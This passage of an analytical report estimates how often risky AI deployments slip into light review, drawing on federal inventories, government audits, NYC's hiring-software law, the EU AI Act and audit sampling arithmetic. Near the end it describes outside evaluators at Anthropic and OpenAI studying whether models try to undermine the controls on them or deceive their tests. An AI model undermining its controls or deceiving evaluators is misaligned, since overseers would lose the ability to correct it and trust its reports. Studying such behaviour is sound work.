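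The traveller app is the clearest procedural failure, because OMB requires a public justification for every exemption. But a missing justification doesn't prove that the app needed the heavier tier. A reviewer would have to find out what happens when the app fails to recognise someone. The exemption may be correct if the traveller joins the queue for a human officer, but it probably isn't if officers treat the failure as grounds for suspicion.

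### What the counts cannot show

HHS's count of two high-impact uses is consistent with almost any miss rate. If those two are the only uses that needed the heavy tier, the miss rate is zero. If all 13 exemptions were mistakes, HHS missed 13 of the 15 uses that needed the heavy tier, or 87 per cent, even though only about 3 per cent of its light-tier uses would be misclassified. The miss rate could be even higher, because some of the 432 uses that HHS never presumed high-impact may also belong in the heavy tier.

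VA's high share does not prove that its sorting is accurate either. The department could have over-classified its voice bot and still missed a risky program elsewhere. To check the sorting, someone would have to examine individual uses at both departments, including those with the ordinary "not high-impact" label, and apply the same reading of "principal basis" to all of them.

The high-impact label also does not show that a use has the required safeguards. AI Analytics found an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses, and no answer for 317. Many of those blanks are allowed, because OMB requires agencies to fill in the safeguard fields only for uses in full operation. But Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. An agency that often applies the label but leaves the fields blank may protect people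 no better than one that rarely applies it.

The inventories have also contained basic errors. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Some omitted required facts, such as whether a use was planned or already running, and two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO did not test whether agencies had assigned uses to the right risk tier, and the high-impact category did not exist yet. OMB has since given agencies clearer instructions, so GAO's figure is not an estimate of errors in the 2025 inventory.

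Some later entries were still wrong about whether a tool was in use. In January 2026, DHS listed an ICE translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, then reported in July that it had been running since June 2025. The January entry correctly labeled the tool high-impact. But because the tool was listed as not yet deployed, DHS did not have to include any information about its safeguards in the inventory, even though officers were already using it.

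## Estimating how often risky uses reach light review

The federal inventories show how many AI uses carry each label, but they don't identify mislabeled uses. No company, hospital or government appears to have published a miss rate or a light-tier error rate for its review of AI deployments. The light-tier error rate is probably low wherever few uses are risky, but on the evidence so far, the miss rate could be anywhere from very low to very high.

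### The nearest audits

The closest government check is the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The auditors picked eight of the department's 82 operational AI uses because their descriptions suggested they were high-impact, and asked for the records behind each tier decision. The department's technology office had not performed or documented the required reviews.

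The auditors chose the eight uses because they looked risky, so eight out of 82 is not an error rate. The remaining 74 may include other risky uses, and a proper review might clear some of the eight. The finding does show that uses can start without anyone recording a tier decision. Also, 73 of the 82 uses had started without the security authorisation that the department's own rules require.

State auditors in Australia examined AI in ten agencies for the Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026). According to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, 13 of the 15 projects they reviewed had gone through the state's assessment framework, and the other two predated it. That is a much better record than the Department of Agriculture's, but it doesn't show whether the assessments were right. Only four of the ten agencies had registers that recorded the AI they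 had formally assessed.

Hospitals have published review schemes but apparently no error rates. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence* describes one such scheme, in which a tool counts as low-risk if a short screen raises no ethical, legal or fairness concerns and any harm is expected to be minor and obvious to the user. The moderate and high ratings depend on an in-depth review.

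Some uses never reach the sorting stage. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that provincial staff visited 400 AI websites between April and August 2025, and that a Microsoft security tool rated 244 of them unsafe. A security score doesn't show what staff used the sites for, but a miss rate based on submitted proposals would omit all of this activity. Suppose an organisation sends 100 of its 500 risky proposals to light review, a miss rate of 20 per cent, and its staff start another 200 risky uses without telling anyone. Then 300 of 700 risky uses, or 43 per cent, did not get full review.

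### Surveys of real systems by legal tier

A few surveys have sorted real AI systems by risk under the EU AI Act. They help estimate how many uses are risky, but not how many of those their owners misclassified. In its survey *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, sorted 106 systems under the drafts then being negotiated. It found 18 per cent high-risk, 42 per cent low-risk and 40 per cent unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. The unclear cases it discusses concern critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

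The collection later grew to 641 systems in the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). The database is now mainly of historical interest because its analysis dates from 2023 and ignores the exception for minor tasks. The institute also cautions that most of the systems are industrial.

The newest survey, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, covers 628 German AI startups under the final Act. The researchers could not classify 69 of them. They rated 25.4 per cent of the other 559 high-risk and conclude that the European Commission's 2021 estimate of 5 to 15 per cent does not apply to German startups.

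The Commission estimated the share of AI applications that are high-risk, whereas the survey counts startups and gives each one the label of its riskiest product, so that conclusion doesn't follow. The 628 startups had 2,451 uses of AI between them. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had just one high-risk use, the share of uses would be about 6 per cent, inside the Commission's range. Applying the exception for minor tasks, which the survey did not do, would lower the share further.

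The same survey comes close to measuring a miss rate. Five language models, all since superseded, voted on each classification, and two human reviewers then accepted or corrected the result.

| Final label after human review | Software chose high-risk | Software chose transparency duties | Software chose low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 |
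| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The software missed none of the 142 high-risk startups and wrongly put 55 of the other 417, or 13 per cent, in the high-risk tier. The true number of misses is probably above zero. The reviewers saw the software's label before deciding, which makes a plausible mistake easy to accept. The researchers had also revised the software's instructions after checking early results, and the table leaves out the 69 hardest cases. Since each startup has only one label, a missed high-risk product would not show up if the software had caught another one at the same company. The result is decent evidence that software can err towards caution on public product descriptions, but weak evidence about proposals from teams that want to launch.

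### What different miss rates would look like

Without a measured rate, it is still possible to work out what an organisation would see in its light tier under different assumptions. Let *p* be the share of uses that are risky, *m* the miss rate and *f* the share of low-risk uses that go to full review. The risky uses in light review then make up *pm* of all uses, and the low-risk ones make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). This gives

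light-tier error rate = *pm* ÷ [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

In the table below, *f* is 10 per cent, as in the earlier example of 10,000 launches. All the figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real organisation. The number in brackets is how many risky uses per 10,000 launches would reach light review.

| Share of uses that are risky | Miss rate 10% | Miss rate 20% | Miss rate 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
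| 2% | 0.2% (20) | 0.5% (40) | 0.8% (70) |
| 5% | 0.6% (50) | 1.2% (100) | 2.0% (175) |
| 10% | 1.2% (100) | 2.4% (200) | 4.1% (350) |

The range of miss rates is a guess, loosely based on artificial tests. The model that Davvetas and colleagues tested missed at most 12 per cent of invented high-risk scenarios. In the experiment by Hanif and colleagues, people without the decision tree misclassified about a third of the obvious cases. Those errors covered all four tiers and included ratings that were too high as well as too low, so the share of high-risk cases people missed may have been lower or higher than a third.

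Two cells in the table show a light-tier error rate of 1.2 per cent. A company that measured this rate could be missing one in ten of its risky uses if 10 per cent of its proposals are risky, or one in five if 5 per cent are. It would need to estimate the share of risky proposals separately to know how well its sorting works.

Sending more harmless uses to full review raises the light-tier error rate only slightly. If 5 per cent of uses are risky and the miss rate is 20 per cent, raising *f* from 10 to 30 per cent increases the error rate from 1.2 to 1.5 per cent. Out of 10,000 uses, 100 risky ones reach light review in both cases, while the number of harmless uses in full review triples from 950 to 2,850.

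### Why a research board's error rate does not carry over

Hall and colleagues found that one in six exempt protocols needed more review. That figure can't simply be applied to AI, because the miss rate it implies depends on the size of the light tier.

Take 100 protocols, 40 of them exempt. If one in six of the 40 is in the wrong tier, then about 6.7 studies that needed a board's review didn't get it. The other 60 did. Assuming that all 60 needed it, the miss rate is 6.7 ÷ (6.7 + 60), or 10 per cent. The same error rate gives very different answers with other volumes:

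| Exempt, out of 100 | Exempt but needed review | Reviewed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3 | 80 | 4% |
| 40 | 6.7 | 60 | 10% |
| 61 | 10.2 | 39 | 21% |
| 90 | 15 | 10 | 60% |

The row with 61 exempt protocols matches the University of Colorado Colorado Springs. An earlier calculation with that university's figures gave two-thirds because it counted only studies that needed full-board review, whereas this table also counts those that needed expedited review.

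All four miss rates are too low if some of the reviewed studies could have been exempt. If half of the 60 reviewed studies in the second row didn't need review, the miss rate rises from 10 to 18 per cent, because the 6.7 missed studies are then a larger share of the studies that needed review.

The one-in-six figure can produce an impossible result when applied to AI. In the 10,000-launch example, 8,650 launches went to light review, and a sixth of those is about 1,440, but the example contains only 500 risky launches. For the error rate to be that high, at least 14 per cent of all launches would have to be risky, which is possible at a company that sells hiring software but unlikely at one that mostly adjusts the layout of an app.

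### What is different about AI

Four differences between AI deployments and research studies probably affect the error rates. The table gives the likely direction of each effect compared with research boards. Nobody has measured these effects, so the confidence ratings are judgements.

| Difference | Miss rate | Light-tier error rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger volume, mostly minor changes | Probably higher | Probably lower | Low for the miss rate, fairly high for the light-tier rate |
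| Faster change after approval | Higher over time | Higher over time | Fairly high for the direction, none for the size |
| One model in many settings | Probably higher | Probably higher | Moderate |
| Less settled categories | Higher if applicants decide doubtful cases | Higher if applicants decide doubtful cases | Moderate |

A company like Meta reviews far more projects in a year than a typical university board. If most of the extra cases are trivial, misclassified cases make up a smaller share of the light tier. The extra cases also leave reviewers less time for each one, which should make them miss more. But a company with that many cases can afford better software and gets more practice, so its miss rate could instead be lower.

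A correct tier decision can become wrong if the tool or its use changes after approval. *Traffic Light Coding System for Engaging With AI in Surgery*, a proposal for surgeons, warns that new functions in updated software can blur the line between low-risk and medium-risk tools. In the 10,000-launch example, suppose that 2 per cent of the harmless uses in light review become risky within a year and nobody reopens their tier decisions. That adds 171 uses to the 100 already missed. Even with no new mistakes by reviewers, the miss rate doubles from 20 to 40 per cent and the light-tier error rate rises from 1.2 to 3.1 per cent.

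Reuse matters because the tier depends on the use, not the model. appliedAI Institute gives the example of software that predicts when machines will need maintenance, which may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine, where it could count as critical infrastructure. A tool that plans shifts from expected customer numbers may be low-risk but can become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. Reviewers who approve the tool once may miss the later use. Errors will also come in batches. If one badly written template let through 50 of the 400 risky launches that the example company now catches, the company's miss rate would rise from 20 to 30 per cent.

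Schnitzer and colleagues contrast the AI Act's unsettled categories with the EU's medical device rules, which build on decades of practice. Unclear categories cause some uses to be classified too strictly and others too leniently. Participants in an experiment by Hanif and colleagues placed a social robot for autistic children anywhere from limited risk to prohibited. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 should settle some cases, but their list of examples is not exhaustive (Wilson Sonsini, *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk Under EU AI Act*, 2026).

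Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, expect errors to favour lighter tiers if providers can choose how to measure risk. They call this "risk hacking". The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it doesn't specify how to combine them or which event the probability refers to. Suppose a program wrongly flags one benefit claimant in 10,000 for fraud. Its provider could truthfully report a 0.01 per cent chance of harm per decision, even though the chance of wrongly flagging at least one person over a year of 50,000 decisions is more than 99 per cent. Gasiola and colleagues make a legal argument and give no data on how often providers do this, but their argument is consistent with providers' incentive to launch early.

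The default for unclear cases could matter more than the reviewers' accuracy. In appliedAI's 2023 sample, about 19 systems were clearly high-risk and 42 were unclear. Suppose half of the unclear ones were high-risk. A company that sent every unclear case to light review would miss 21 of 40 high-risk systems, even if it sorted all the clear cases perfectly. If it sent the unclear cases to full review instead, it would miss none but would conduct 21 unnecessary full reviews.

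## Audits that find misclassified uses

An organisation could replace many of these assumptions with measurements by auditing its own tier decisions. Meta says it audits its automated decisions but has published no results. A risky use can escape full review because a sorter misread the rules, because the applicant's description was wrong or went out of date, or because nobody submitted the use at all. Each audit method finds some of these mistakes but rarely detects others.

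| Method | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random re-review of light-tier files | Misread rules | Wrong or incomplete descriptions |
| Targeted sampling | Errors of a kind the auditor expects | Errors nobody thought to look for |
| Blind double sorting | Rules that people read differently | Mistakes both sorters make |
| Invented test cases | Careless or poorly trained sorters | The way real applicants describe their projects |
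| Checks of actual use | Wrong or outdated descriptions | Activity that leaves no record |
| Complaints and incident reports | Harm that nobody foresaw | Harm the victims can't see |
| Searches for unsubmitted uses | Uses that skipped the sorting | Free tools on private devices |

### Re-reviewing light-tier cases at random

The simplest audit is to draw light-tier cases at random and have an experienced reviewer assign each tier again, much as Hall and colleagues did with research protocols. Let *c* be the light-tier error rate. Each case drawn then has a 1 − *c* chance of being in the right tier, and the chance that a sample of *n* cases contains at least one error is

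1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

| Light-tier error rate | Cases needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| One in six, as in Hall's exempt protocols | 17 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1.16%, or 100 of 8,650, as in the 10,000-launch example | 258 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |

The results are sensitive to rounding. At exactly 1.2 per cent, 249 cases are enough. A sample of 17 files would probably expose the problem at an ethics board like those in Hall's study, but would have only an 18 per cent chance of finding an error at the example company.

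If the company checks 258 light-tier cases and finds none misclassified, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the tier's error rate is below 1.16 per cent. But at a rate just below that, almost one risky launch in five would still go without full review.

An audit that finds a few errors also leaves the error rate uncertain. A sample of 258 light-tier cases should contain about three errors, which would put the tier's error rate somewhere between 0.2 and 3.4 per cent, or between about 20 and 290 risky launches. Since full review catches another 400, the share of risky launches missed could be anywhere from 5 to 42 per cent. Checking 2,000 cases would narrow that range to roughly 14 to 27 per cent, but would take one person about a year at an hour a case. The company would also have to re-review part of its full-review queue to learn that 400 of those cases are really risky.

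The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If half of the errors look correct on paper, the company needs 517 cases instead of 258. The benefits chatbot would look correct, because its file contains nothing about health data.

### Looking where errors are likely

An auditor can save time by starting with the files most likely to be misclassified. Suppose a search of the 8,650 light-tier files for words such as "health", "applicant" and "child" finds 500 files that contain 60 of the 100 errors. Checking a random 24 of those 500 files would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

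The 12 per cent error rate in that group is about ten times the rate in the light tier as a whole, so the auditor must not report it as the overall figure. To estimate the overall rate correctly, the auditor needs to draw a second, random sample from the other 8,150 files and weight each group's error rate by the group's size. The second sample also gives the auditor some chance of finding the remaining 40 errors, which the search words missed.

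Universities use targeted sampling to monitor studies after approval. Rutgers' *Post-Approval Monitoring Assessment* (2024) lets the university's quality-assurance team choose studies, including exempt ones, by factors such as vulnerable participants, department, funder and earlier findings. The team tries not to pick the same researcher twice in a calendar year, which spreads the burden but delays finding out that a researcher keeps making the same mistake. Directors of the ethics boards may also advise on the selection. They probably know where the problems are, but they have a stake in which of their boards' decisions the team reviews.

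The University of Nebraska Medical Center's routine monitoring programme leaves out exempt studies. The 2018 version of its *Post-Approval Monitoring of Research* sets a target of at least twelve non-exempt studies a year, if enough staff are available, and gives minimal-risk research the lowest priority. This is a sensible way to prevent injuries, since riskier studies can do more damage, but the routine visits cannot find a risky study that someone wrongly exempted.

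### Comparing the real activity with its description

Auditors can find some errors only by looking at what people are doing, because the original application doesn't show them. Iowa State University's *PI Self-Assessment* (2019) lists common findings from monitoring visits to exempt studies. These include researchers changing their procedures so that some no longer fit the exempt categories, adding physical interventions, and collecting identifiers against the protocol.

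This list, like Texas A&M University-San Antonio's, has no counts. The two lists are similar enough that one university may have adapted the other's, so they are better treated as one piece of evidence.

Monitors also have to decide how much warning to give. Nebraska's policy rules out unannounced routine visits and gives researchers a copy of the checklist beforehand. Iowa State tells researchers that the aim is not to "catch" them. A friendly visit encourages people to admit mistakes and ask questions. Even with notice, a researcher can't easily undo a survey that has already gone out, but a few weeks is enough time for researchers to tidy their paperwork.

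For AI, an auditor can often read usage logs instead. If 2 per cent of the benefits chatbot's conversations mention a health condition, a random sample of 149 conversations has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. An auditor could read that sample and correct the description within an afternoon or two. The auditor would also see employees' medical details, so the company should first have software remove names. Logs from the approved tool would not include a diagnosis that an employee pastes into some other chatbot.

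Federal investigators have found more serious departures from the research rules. HHS lists the types of noncompliance that its Office for Human Research Protections has found and links to the office's letters. Five letters to four institutions, dated from 2013 to 2020, are listed for non-exempt research that went ahead without a board's review or approval. The institutions were Boston University Medical Center, East Tennessee State University, the University of Texas at San Antonio and Bloomsburg University of Pennsylvania.

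Other letters concern studies that did reach a board or an administrator but got too light a review. In 2015 the office found that Howard University had exempted research that went beyond the permitted categories, and had used an exemption for existing data or specimens when some of the material did not exist yet. An auditor could catch the second mistake by comparing two dates in the file. A 2022 letter to the Biomedical Research Alliance of New York is listed under misuse of expedited review.

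These findings show that under-classification happens, but the few letters can't be used to estimate how often. Their number depends on which institutions the office investigated, and the list doesn't include how many studies the office examined.

### Sorting the same cases twice

In blind double sorting, two people assign tiers to the same proposals without seeing each other's answers. Their disagreements point to rules that need rewriting. The auditor can also use the overlap between their answers to estimate how many risky uses both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

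Suppose each sorter correctly flags 400 risky launches, and 320 launches are on both lists. The second sorter caught 320 of the first sorter's 400, or 80 per cent. If the two make their mistakes independently, the second sorter should have caught about 80 per cent of all risky launches. It caught 400, so the estimated total is 500. The two lists together contain 480 different launches, so about 20 are on neither list.

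This estimate goes badly wrong when the sorters tend to miss the same launches. Suppose there are still 500 risky launches and each sorter still flags 400, but both overlook launches whose descriptions don't mention sensitive data, and 380 launches are on both lists. The same calculation now gives 421 risky launches. The lists contain 420 different launches, so the estimate implies that the sorters missed only one, when they actually missed 80.

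Pairing an engineer with a lawyer, or a person with a language model, should make shared mistakes less common, but it can't help when both read the same wrong description. Someone must also settle the disagreements, because harmless launches on either list of risky ones would distort the total. A company could limit the work by having both reviewers sort a random sample of 1,000 launches, of which about 50 would be risky.

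### Invented cases and GAO's fake device

Invented proposals, like the mock protocols that GAO suggested for research boards, let an auditor measure a miss rate without searching thousands of harmless cases. If a company slips 50 invented risky proposals into its queue and ten go to light review, the miss rate for such proposals is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 10 to 34 per cent. At the example company, an auditor would have to re-review around 750 light-tier files to get a similar range.

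GAO tested US research boards with invented material in 2008 and 2009. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that investigators created a fictitious company, a researcher with a counterfeit medical licence and a device that supposedly helped women heal after surgery. They gave the device false specifications and made it resemble several of FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices. They then sent the protocol to three independent boards (boards outside the institution doing the research).

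One board unanimously approved the study after minor edits, and its minutes record the members' view that the device was "probably very safe". The investigators had told this board that FDA had cleared the device, and nobody on the board checked FDA's public database. The other two boards asked detailed questions that the investigators could not answer. An employee of one called the protocol "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

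The device's classification mattered as well as the vote, because a trial of a significant-risk device needs approval from both the FDA and a board, while a board alone can approve a trial of a lower-risk device. But sending the protocol to a stricter tier of review inside the approving board would not have helped, because its members had already considered it and voted, relying on facts that the applicant had made up.

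Three boards are too few to estimate a failure rate. With one failure, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 91 per cent. The investigators also chose boards with less demanding initial paperwork, which may have made approval more likely. The test does show that boards can reach opposite conclusions about a dangerous study. The multi-site studies could not show this because their protocols were low-risk.

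A company can more easily run such tests on its own reviewers, because a senior manager who knows which proposals are fake can stop them before anything launches. Making the fake proposals realistic is harder, since real descriptions leave things out. The auditor could submit the same system twice, once with a full description and once as a sales team might describe it, and see whether the tier changes. When software assigns the tiers, a company can run hundreds of such pairs at little cost.

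### New York City's hiring-software law

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced an unusually full record of what outsiders can and can't find. Since July 2023, employers that use software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly audit for racial and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

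Each employer decides whether its own practice fits that definition. Two employers could use the same program, weigh its scores differently and correctly reach opposite answers.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by failing to publish an audit. Some may not use the kind of software the law covers, some may have decided that their use falls outside its definition, and others may have hidden the report deep in a website or ignored the law. Because an outsider can't tell these cases apart, the article calls the result "null compliance" and gives no violation rate.

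Anyone trying to count misclassified AI uses from public registers would face the same difficulty. The published audits may also overrepresent employers with good results. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for detecting discrimination in selection rates, and employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It received very few in the law's first two years (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Auditors from the state comptroller's office tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline. The department responsible never received 75 per cent of the test calls (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer (Timko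 and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

Even a perfect hotline would miss many problems, because a rejected applicant seldom knows that software ranked the applications, let alone how much weight the recruiter gave the ranking. Complaints can alert an auditor to harm that nobody predicted, but a lack of complaints is poor evidence that people are safe. The department nevertheless told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

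The comptroller's office also repeated some of the department's own checks. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's office reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, with matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. These problems were not confirmed, and some companies may have had more than one, but a gap that large suggests that the department's review was superficial.

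The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published bias audits, so each had already accepted that the law might apply to it. The re-check tested how well the department examined published audits, but it could not find employers that had wrongly decided they were exempt, the closest counterpart to under-classification. To look for those employers, the auditors searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that might be using covered software. This is slower than checking a website, but it doesn't depend on the employer's own decision about whether the law applies.

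### Finding uses that nobody submitted

Governments have also had trouble finding their own AI uses. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports on another of the comptroller's audits, which found that New York City still had no complete inventory of AI tools in April 2026. The city relied on its agencies to report the tools they used, and some risk assessments were voluntary.

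BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* describes a 2025 audit of New York State agencies, which found that the Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition system from review. The department was the only audited agency with its own AI oversight policies. The state technology office's guidelines clearly counted facial recognition systems as AI. According to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025), the auditors asked the department to work with that office to check whether the system complied with state policy. The exemption doesn't prove that the system was harming anyone.

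Auditors can search for missing uses by comparing the register with records kept for other reasons. Invoices and software licences show what an organisation bought, and network logs show which AI websites its staff visit, as they did in Ontario. These records miss some uses. A supplier may add an AI feature to a program the organisation bought years ago, and no new invoice will show it. Staff may use a free chatbot on their own phones. A short amnesty, in which people can register a tool without punishment, might uncover some of these uses, although people with the most to hide would be the least likely to come forward.

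### The EU's power to reclassify a system

Under Article 80 of the EU AI Act, a national regulator can do more than report a misclassified system. The power applies when a provider has used the exception for minor tasks to keep a system in one of the listed areas out of the high-risk tier. It works in four steps:

1. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, has sufficient reason to think that the system is high-risk and evaluates the classification.
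2. If the authority concludes that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and can set a deadline.
3. If the system is in use beyond that country, the authority informs the European Commission and the other member states. The provider must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU.
4. If the provider does not comply in time, it faces fines, and the authority can restrict the system or remove it from the market.

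A provider can also be fined for misclassifying a system to avoid the requirements. Intent may be hard to prove, and the main evidence will probably be the written assessment that the provider had to prepare. If the provider of the recruitment program that hides applications without a required certificate honestly described the filter in its assessment and called it procedural, the misclassification looks like a mistake. It looks much more deliberate if the provider left the filter out.

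Authorities can use the EU database to choose systems for checks, although the 2026 amendments reduced the information providers must enter. They can also act on complaints, which anyone can submit under Article 85. Incident reports will help less, because the Article 73 duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of high-risk systems, and a provider that has classified its system as not high-risk won't think it has to report.

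An authority can see the provider's reasons for choosing a tier and overrule that choice. But Article 80 doesn't require the authority to publish its conclusion, so an employer using a similar program from another company might never learn that the authority had rejected the exception. Nobody can yet judge how well this power works, because the high-risk duties for the listed areas don't start until December 2027.

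### Utah's shrinking checks on an AI prescriber

Utah has tied the amount of checking to the number of cases already seen. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which software from a company called Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments for the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review:

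| Patients | Check by a physician |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| Later patients | Checks a weekly sample |

If physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent. Rarer errors could easily remain, since one that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61 per cent chance of not occurring among the first 500.

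The final stage's ability to detect errors depends on the size of the weekly sample. With 20 prescriptions a week and an error rate of 1 per cent, physicians would have an 18 per cent chance of seeing an error in any one week and an 87 per cent chance over ten weeks. That would be fast enough for a mild skin treatment but much too slow for a drug that could cause serious injury.

These reviews check the software's prescriptions, but the state decides whether the software may prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months from launch and covers only the service the company proposed. Under the agreement, Utah relaxes certain rules but does not endorse the product. Other states could learn a lot from the pilot if Utah published how often physicians disagreed with the software and what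 happened to the patients.

A company could treat a new fast-track template in the same way. Reviewers would read the first 100 uses before launch and the next 400 soon afterwards, then check a random sample after that. A change that reopens the tier decision, such as a new model or a new group of users, should also send the template back to the first stage, because the earlier results were for a different system.

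### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its internal systems comparable to an employee's. Under the test of independence in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

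METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the reasoning.

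OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

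NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had said he would grant. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

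None of these projects audits how the companies sort their ordinary product launches. METR comes closest, because it has also reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, which contain the company's judgements about the danger of its deployed models. Transluce could find a tier error indirectly, since OpenAI may choose too few safeguards for a model if its tests miss deceptive behaviour. But an evaluator who studies the model might not notice that a product team had sent a risky new feature to light review.

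The companies could extend the same access to tier decisions with fairly little effort. An evaluator working in the office could sample 258 light-tier approvals, read the files, question the teams and publish the number of errors. That number would reveal no product secrets, so the usual argument for redaction would be weak.

### Independence, written reasons and the power to reopen

GAO's undercover work included an extreme example of a reviewer without independence. Besides the fake device company, the investigators set up a fake ethics board and advertised it with the promise "Fast Approval!" A real company sent the board a protocol involving invasive surgery. HHS also accepted the board as the fake company's reviewer, so the investigators could have approved their own study.

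Conflicts of interest inside a real organisation are milder, but they bias audits in the same direction. An auditor who reports to the head of product launches will face complaints about every delay, and one who helped write the template may read its conditions generously. New York's comptroller had no stake in the city department's earlier reviews, which may partly explain why the comptroller's auditors found so much more. The drawback of independence is that outsiders take longer to understand a system and can miss facts that any engineer on the team would know. Giving outside evaluators the same access as employees is a reasonable way to reduce these problems, provided that their income doesn't depend on pleasing the company.

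The auditor also needs a written reason for each tier. If the benefits chatbot's file contains only the words "low risk", an auditor can disagree with the label but has little to test. If the reason given is "light review, because the tool handles no personal data", the auditor can look for personal data in the logs. A specific reason also shows whether the error came from a false fact, which calls for better questions on the form, or from a misreading of the rules, which calls for better guidance or training. At the US Department of Agriculture, auditors could not make this kind of check because the department lacked records for the eight uses they selected.

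Writing a one-sentence reason for each of 8,650 approvals would take about 290 hours at two minutes each, but software can draft most of them from the applicants' answers. Each reason should name the deciding fact, because a standard paragraph pasted into every file would be no more useful than the words "low risk".

An audit protects people only if someone can act on its findings. In New York, the department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Citing a lack of resources, it declined to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified, to study why so few people complained, or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no authority to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement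 but that the department rarely uses it.

A company's internal auditor should therefore be able to send a use back to the sorting stage without the product team's consent. When the error came from a template, the auditor should also be able to reopen the other uses that relied on it. In the hospital group's case, an auditor who finds the tool that ranked job applicants should then check every department that uses the summary template.

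Teams may reasonably object that they can't build on an approval that someone may withdraw at any time. A company can address most of this concern by requiring evidence that a use was put in the wrong tier before anyone reopens the decision. Reopening a decision also doesn't have to mean switching the system off. The benefits chatbot could keep answering questions about parental leave while its reviewers decided what to do about the diagnoses.
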